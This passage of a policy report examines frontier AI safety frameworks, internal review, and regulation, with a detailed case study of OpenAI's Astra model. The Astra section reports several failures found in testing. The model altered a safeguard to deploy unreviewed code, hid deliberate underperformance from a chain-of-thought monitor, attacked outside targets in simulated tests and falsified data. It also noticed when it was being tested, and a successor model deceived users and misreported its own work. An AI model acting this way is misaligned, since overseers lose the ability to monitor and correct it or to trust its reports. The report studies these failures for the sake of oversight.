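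The rule is easiest to follow when the safeguards cause little disruption. A filter for biological questions inconveniences a small share of users, and the company can remove it if the concern proves unfounded. When the company must stop training a model, acting on equally uncertain evidence can set it back by months, so it has much more reason to argue that the evidence is not yet strong enough.

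### AI that automates AI research

Capability thresholds are hardest to set for automated AI research. As models progress from suggesting lines of code to writing whole programs and then designing experiments, they become more useful at every stage, with no obvious point at which they become dangerous. The harm is also indirect, because faster AI research would bring other dangers sooner.

The three frameworks set their thresholds at different points. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving each of the company's researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 version has one level for AI progress substantially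 faster than historical rates, and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost.

There are also two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling in the pace at which AI abilities improve, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. The doubling counts only if the company observes or expects it relative to both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

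Doubling the pace means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the number of productive researchers would not necessarily double the pace, because they might run out of computing power for their experiments.

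In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose slower growth in computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research restored it. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing process, and a steady pace is weak evidence of one. But this rule means AI could already be doing a large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

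The pace has also proved difficult to measure. When Anthropic prepared its February 2026 risk report, most of its autonomy tests had saturated, and it relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. With Anthropic's example as the baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, and that difference is far too small for these methods to detect.

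METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's broader assessment in November estimated that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). The assessment attributed most of the increase in pace, with some uncertainty, to AI's own contribution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from this assessment that the threshold has been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study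 or see the redacted evidence.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. It makes sense to allow forecasts because benchmarks can detect faster research only after it has produced better models. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

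The finding also leaves it unclear which model, if any, now triggers a review that Anthropic's policy requires. Under the policy, a heavily redacted risk report needs a full external review if it covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. But a doubling in the pace of research describes a company and its whole series of models, not a single model. The day before the filing, Anthropic also said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold.

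At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an internal method that finds jailbreaks better than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met a version of the last goal for its biological-weapons filters in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding than its own plans. For example, it recommends that a developer show that even its chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

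OpenAI's framework sets a higher threshold than Anthropic's but requires a stricter response. The top of METR's range for Anthropic, three times the earlier pace, would still fall short of OpenAI's fivefold criterion. If OpenAI's own research became five times faster before the company had defined adequate safeguards, the framework would call for a halt, but each week the company took to recognise the change would bring as much progress as five weeks in 2024. Anthropic's lower threshold gives more warning but does not by itself oblige the company to slow down.

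*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. In an essay published that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. No company covered by such a law could relax it by revising its own policy.

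## Internal review and the case of OpenAI's Astra

A capability threshold can slow a company down only if someone there has the authority to enforce it. Companies handle enforcement through internal review, in which people who did not build the model judge whether the company may train it further, use it or release it.

The process involves four roles. Builders train the model. Assessors test it for dangerous abilities and measure how well the safeguards work. Checkers look for mistakes in the assessors' work, such as a test that was too easy or a result interpreted too optimistically. Deciders choose whether to go ahead and accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf.

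The roles need some independence from one another. In the water company, the engineer who designed the shut-off would be a poor choice to inspect it, because the same mistaken assumption could spoil both the design and the inspection. But separate job titles achieve little if the manager who wants the tank back in service also appoints the inspector and can ignore the inspector's report.

### Who advises and who can block

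Research and engineering teams build the models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies differ in how they arrange the other roles.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Staff who write a capabilities report and a safeguards report | Staff who write the risk reports | Staff who run evaluations and write safety cases |
| Check | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer, with comments from staff and outside reviewers | Internal safety councils |
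| Decide | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | A corporate governance body, such as one of the councils |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Its members read a capabilities report, which contains the test results, and a safeguards report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the remaining risk. They can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they should try to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

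The group can't block anything. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes every final decision and can do so without the group's participation. Company leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The group has some influence, partly because OpenAI documents its reasoning and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. A chief executive who overruled the group could therefore expect some of the staff to find out.

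OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and none of the other three members was an OpenAI executive. The committee and the full board can delay a release until the company addresses their safety concerns, and under the 2025 framework the board can reverse a decision by the chief executive. (The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for board oversight.) But neither OpenAI document requires the committee's approval before a release, so its members have to notice a problem and step in. They learn about each model largely from briefings by the executives whose decisions they oversee, though they also meet the safety teams.

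Anthropic's internal reviewer formally had more power than OpenAI's. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether safeguards were adequate. Before a release, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. But in October 2024 the company had made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the person checking the models also helped lead the research that produced them.

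Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model at a critical level can go into general release only if a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The February 2025 version named three councils that might make that decision, including the company's AGI Safety Council. Such a council can block a release, but it is part of the company that wants to sell the model.

### August 2026: a level OpenAI could not rule out

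OpenAI's arrangement had its hardest public test in late summer 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) had confirmed that it still based its management of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework. No OpenAI model had yet reached the framework's Critical level. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in.

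On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It stopped only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

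The framework's rule about safeguards during development also covers models that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level, and a partial pause satisfies it. The pause does not clearly satisfy the framework's other requirement at that level, which is to halt development until the company has specified a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI could argue that this requirement did not apply yet, because failing to rule out a level is different from finding that a model has reached it. But companies usually can't prove that a model lacks an ability, so a rule that takes full effect only after they find the ability may take effect late.

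In the announcement, OpenAI gave no test scores and did not say who had made the decision or how much work had stopped. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official confirms that the company "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders could not tell how long the delay was.

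OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a "significant number" of other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research to move first. OpenAI did not say what share of its work these made up. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

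When OpenAI's new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The Safety Advisory Group has no comparable power, since company leaders can go ahead while its members are still unsure. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. The company's strictest internal controls therefore apply to individual workloads and internal use, while executives still use their own judgement to decide whether to release a model.

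### 1 September: the level confirmed

Twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed in a post that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, its first model to do so. In the same post, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

This time the company published evidence of the ability. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones, on which Astra also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts then had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. Astra broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to break through those of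 a browser version that lacked some defences, and another 12 hours to do the same to the official version.

In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that result to keep Astra at the lower High level. It relied instead on its own more alarming findings, which is some evidence that the assessment was honest. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's work, because the company withheld the products' names and the details of the attacks to protect systems that might still have the flaws.

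The post was much less precise about how good the safeguards had to be. They had to "robustly prevent" attackers from misusing Astra, and to rapidly detect and contain the model's own unauthorised actions. OpenAI gave no figure for how robust or rapid the safeguards had to be. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI set out detailed security practices only for High models and said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It was still working on the update when it classified Astra.

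OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, and publicly confirmed the Critical level four days later. As a result, the halt on development also never had to operate by itself. This order is consistent with the framework if the company had already specified a Critical standard internally. Outsiders could see the list of new protections, but not a finished standard to compare them with.

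### 3 September: release with limits

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI says in its system card that the internal safeguards report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the protections were sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary of the report because the full version contains details that could help attackers.

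OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers; approved defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration attacks in its ordinary configuration and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders use such demonstrations to find out which flaws are urgent, but an impostor who got into the programme could obtain them too, so much of the protection depends on how well OpenAI checks applicants. The company acknowledges in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the restrictions will also hinder some legitimate security work.

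The published results on ordinary misuse were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. Four private organisations attacked the complete system, with more feedback on what it blocked than ordinary users get, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

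The evidence about what the model might do without a malicious user was more mixed. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks and counted 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, the model altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. On very hard hacking exercises with decoy targets nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none.

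But Astra had also become harder to monitor, which OpenAI does partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Researchers told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all cases with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably", although in this test the model had been told to deceive. In other tests, monitors that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on the decoys, and they always noticed when Astra was secretly working on difficult mathematics.

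OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this decline on the day of release. The company answered that the model's alignment is the main protection and monitoring is an extra layer. The case for release therefore depends heavily on the alignment tests, which are reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Better monitoring would be one way to find out whether it does. The Preparedness Framework covers this situation. When a model at the High or Critical level has shown that it can undermine safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. The full safeguards report may have met this requirement, but the public summary isn't enough to tell.

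### What the outside testers could establish

OpenAI kept its promise to involve outsiders and published results unfavorable to the model. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute could not say how the model would behave in a real one. The institute also ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent.

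Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

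Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on some safety tasks. The review before release had shown that Astra could hide poor work when told to, but not whether it would do such work without being told. The UK AI Security Institute, however, had found no sabotage in its own simulated safety-research tasks.

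OpenAI also changed some of the published evidence after the launch. On 9 September, it expanded the system card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded or monitored. Fortune (2026) found that the company had taken down its launch announcement and republished it with different evaluation figures, which seemed to favour Astra, and that some figures kept changing. A spokesperson replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. The system card has a public change log, so readers can at least see that OpenAI revised it.

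### Late September: GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and OpenAI confirmed it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on how it reported back to users. The company decided to focus on making later models safer.

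For a model as capable as this one, the Preparedness Framework requires a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Signs of deception count as evidence against those safeguards, but the framework sets no threshold for how much deception is too much and leaves that to judgement. Jain explained the decision publicly, but Stanciuc's account does not cover who made it or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee took part.

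It also contains no test scores. The framework ties publication to major deployments, so it did not require OpenAI to publish a system card for a model it withheld. As a result, the public has far less evidence about the release OpenAI stopped than about the one it approved. Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests. Cancelling a release also doesn't show whether a company has stopped using the model internally.

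### Two readings of the Astra case

On the favourable reading, the procedure worked. OpenAI designated its own model Critical when it had reason to hesitate, held back its largest training run, accepted a heavy monitoring burden and restricted functions that customers wanted. It then cancelled a finished product shortly before its developer conference. A company that did not take its framework seriously would probably have done less. The 27 days between the first warning and the release do not prove haste, since work on the safeguards had begun earlier and built on those of previous models.

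Critics who accept all these facts can still object that OpenAI judged itself. Its executives appointed the advisers, controlled the standard and decided that the company had met it. They did so within four weeks, while the document meant to govern such models was still being rewritten. During those weeks they also learned that one of their main methods of detecting misbehaviour had become weaker, but they still released the model.

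It is hard to tell how much the framework contributed to the delay. The two-week training pause followed the July break-in, not the finding about Astra, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful after a public embarrassment. The delay to GPT-6 Astra is still better evidence of restraint than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas many customers would have paid for the ability that caused the delay to GPT-6 Astra.

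Neither decision shows what happens when the people in the four roles disagree. According to the published account of GPT-6 Astra, the advisers and the leadership reached the same conclusion, and OpenAI's announcements do not mention any intervention by the board. It would be more revealing if the Safety Advisory Group opposed a profitable release, or if the board reversed the chief executive's decision. Such a disagreement is plausible, since some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly doubt that their companies' strongest models are safe to release.

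Outside testers only partly fill this gap, since testing a model is different from checking a company's argument that the model is safe enough. METR came closer to checking such an argument when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, but it could do so only because Anthropic chose to allow the review.

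## Government rules and outside inspection

A law can require a company to let outsiders review its safety claims. Most laws on frontier AI so far are milder, requiring companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk and then follow what they published.

### Four kinds of government action

Governments act on frontier AI in four ways. Disclosure rules require companies to tell officials or the public what they are doing, for instance by publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident. Risk-management rules require companies to assess and reduce dangers. Governments can also test models themselves, using their own staff or experts they appoint. Finally, officials may have the power to stop a company from developing, using or releasing a model.

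At the water company, a disclosure rule would require managers to publish their estimate of the leak risk, and a risk-management rule would require them to install the shut-off valve. A government tester would operate the valve herself. An official with the power to block could order the company to empty the tank.

| | Disclosure | Risk management | Government testing | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
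| European Union | Required, mostly to the regulator | Required | Regulator can demand access | Regulator can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California, New York, Illinois | Required, mostly in public | Large developers must follow their own frameworks | None | None |
| US federal government | No general duty | Voluntary accord | Voluntary | No dedicated law, but officials have used export controls |
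| United Kingdom | No dedicated duty | No dedicated duty | Voluntary | None |
| China | Registration of public services | Required, mainly for content | Regulators test services before registering them | Regulators can refuse registration |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer does not need official approval to release the model, but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

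The code of practice sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on the risks of each new model. They agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or they can't find anyone qualified. Their first report is due within two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, and ten days for a death. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company to refuse. Meta has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them, and it can expect more requests for information.

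The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if these don't give it enough information, it can evaluate the model with its own experts, who may ask for the source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. A company can avoid a formal finding by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

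The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that withholds documents or refuses access faces the same maximum, so a developer that expected a damning evaluation would not reduce that maximum by keeping evaluators out.

The European Commission has so far taken a cooperative approach, calling "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool and reserving its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Staffing may also limit enforcement. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in those early cases during the first year, so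 an absence of fines in 2026 would be weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will become.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its abilities and intended uses. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns.

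Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. The framework must address the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

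Singer and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law should also produce evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. Verification is currently the less developed part, since no California official has a right to test a model. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

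The law also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for setting lenient thresholds in it. Every precise promise could therefore lead to a fine, and a company's lawyers may well prefer a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" to a number. Publishing the frameworks encourages stronger promises, because customers, journalists and rival companies can see which developers promise least.

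New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law drops that ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

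Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions, thresholds and structure as close to those of the other two laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a change from requiring companies to document their procedures to requiring them to show that the procedures work.

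| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| Training size | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue limit for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
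| Outside examination | By the AI Office or its experts | None required | None required | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU can fine developers far more than California can. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue. State fines alone are therefore unlikely to change a decision about a major release, though a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could cost it far more through lost contracts and lawsuits.

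The size limits can also miss developers of dangerous models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations when Illinois passed its law, while analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But operations measure the size of a training run rather than what the model can do, so as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same dangerous ability with a run below the limit. A revenue limit can miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. If neither the laboratory nor its affiliates had $500 million in revenue, it would not have to publish a framework in any of the three states, however capable its model.

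### The federal government

Congress has passed no law that makes frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The main federal procedure comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that, under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* adds that officials had considered 90 days, and that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval.

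CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government finished the details of its testing framework in August but had still not published them in September. Whether the framework covers a model depends on the model's cyber abilities, and the threshold is classified. Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) reports that presidential advisers also told companies the tests would, for now, exclude models with published weights. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

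Federal officials have nonetheless restricted releases. Gao recounts that in mid-June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take down two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had individually approved. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called the system "soft compliance" because a company can't realistically refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security. Five Democratic senators asked for the criteria behind these decisions. Without published criteria, a developer can't know in advance how safe a model has to be, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike.

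The federal government has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement under which federal rules could displace state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

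None of these measures is a statute. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor an agency has the authority to cancel state law. A court could still strike down a state law, and a state may narrow its law first. Colorado replaced its act with a narrower one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled.

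Besides competition with China, the industry's main argument for a single national rule is cost. The trade group CCIA estimates, based on its own assumptions, that overriding state laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025, but those cover AI of every kind. The objection that state rules differ is weaker for frontier safety, because the three state laws on it share a template. Among developers, OpenAI wants federal law to replace state law, while Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong.

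### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, is the bill that comes closest to a national rule. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish reports on its models and report incidents. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge continuously whether their safeguards are good enough. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is $1 million per violation per day.

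The bill defines "good enough" as a level at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is stricter than checking whether a company follows its own rules, but it does not cap the risk. Suppose a hypothetical model brings $500 billion in benefits a year and has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so the model passes, even though its risk is 10,000 times higher than a one-in-a-million limit would allow.

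The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the government has to justify the order. No other federal action could restrict a model on these grounds, so the bill would replace improvised interventions like those of June 2026 with a stated procedure.

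As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. In November Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats will hold the House majority from January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances, but nobody has published its full text yet.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

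While Congress debated, the White House made an agreement with the companies. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

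1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

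The layers closely match the roles in internal review, with an outsider added. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of the practices. In the Astra case, OpenAI had internal controls, an advisory group and a board committee independent of management. The outsiders who took part mostly tested the model, and the accord would have added an auditor of OpenAI's controls.

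Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord carries no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also sets no limit on risk or on the speed of development, so each signatory still gains by moving faster than the others. The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers gives the public or a regulator a right to see them. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and the text allows that these measures might later become law. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord only "a start".

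The accord's value will depend on details it leaves open, such as who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what counts as working. If the companies write the standards and hire auditors to apply them, they will decide how they are judged. But a board that has received a written warning from an outside auditor will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

### China

China regulates AI mainly when a service is released to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its model with the internet regulator before launch. Officials can therefore block a launch, a power no American state has. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out the tests in detail. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

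Most of the risks in that standard concern content, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers catastrophic risk more fully than the standard does. It includes loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons, but it is guidance and has no penalties. Chinese developers therefore face strict checks before release, but mostly for dangers other than those in Western safety frameworks.

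### Who inspects, and on what terms

| Body | What it may examine | Basis of its access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models' dangerous abilities and behaviour, and their safeguards | The developer's consent | British taxpayers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models before release, for national security risks | Voluntary agreements | US taxpayers |
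| EU AI Office | Documents, models and source code | Law | EU budget |
| METR | Models, and companies' arguments about risk | The developer's consent, case by case | Donors; developers provide free use of models |
| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | Whether the developer complies | Law requires the developer to hire one | The developer |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Its staff and those of the British institute have no financial reason to please a developer, and governments can give them secret information about who might attack and how. But they work on the developer's timetable. When the British institute ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow Astra, it could only record the gap, whereas an inspector with legal authority could have told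 OpenAI to wait.

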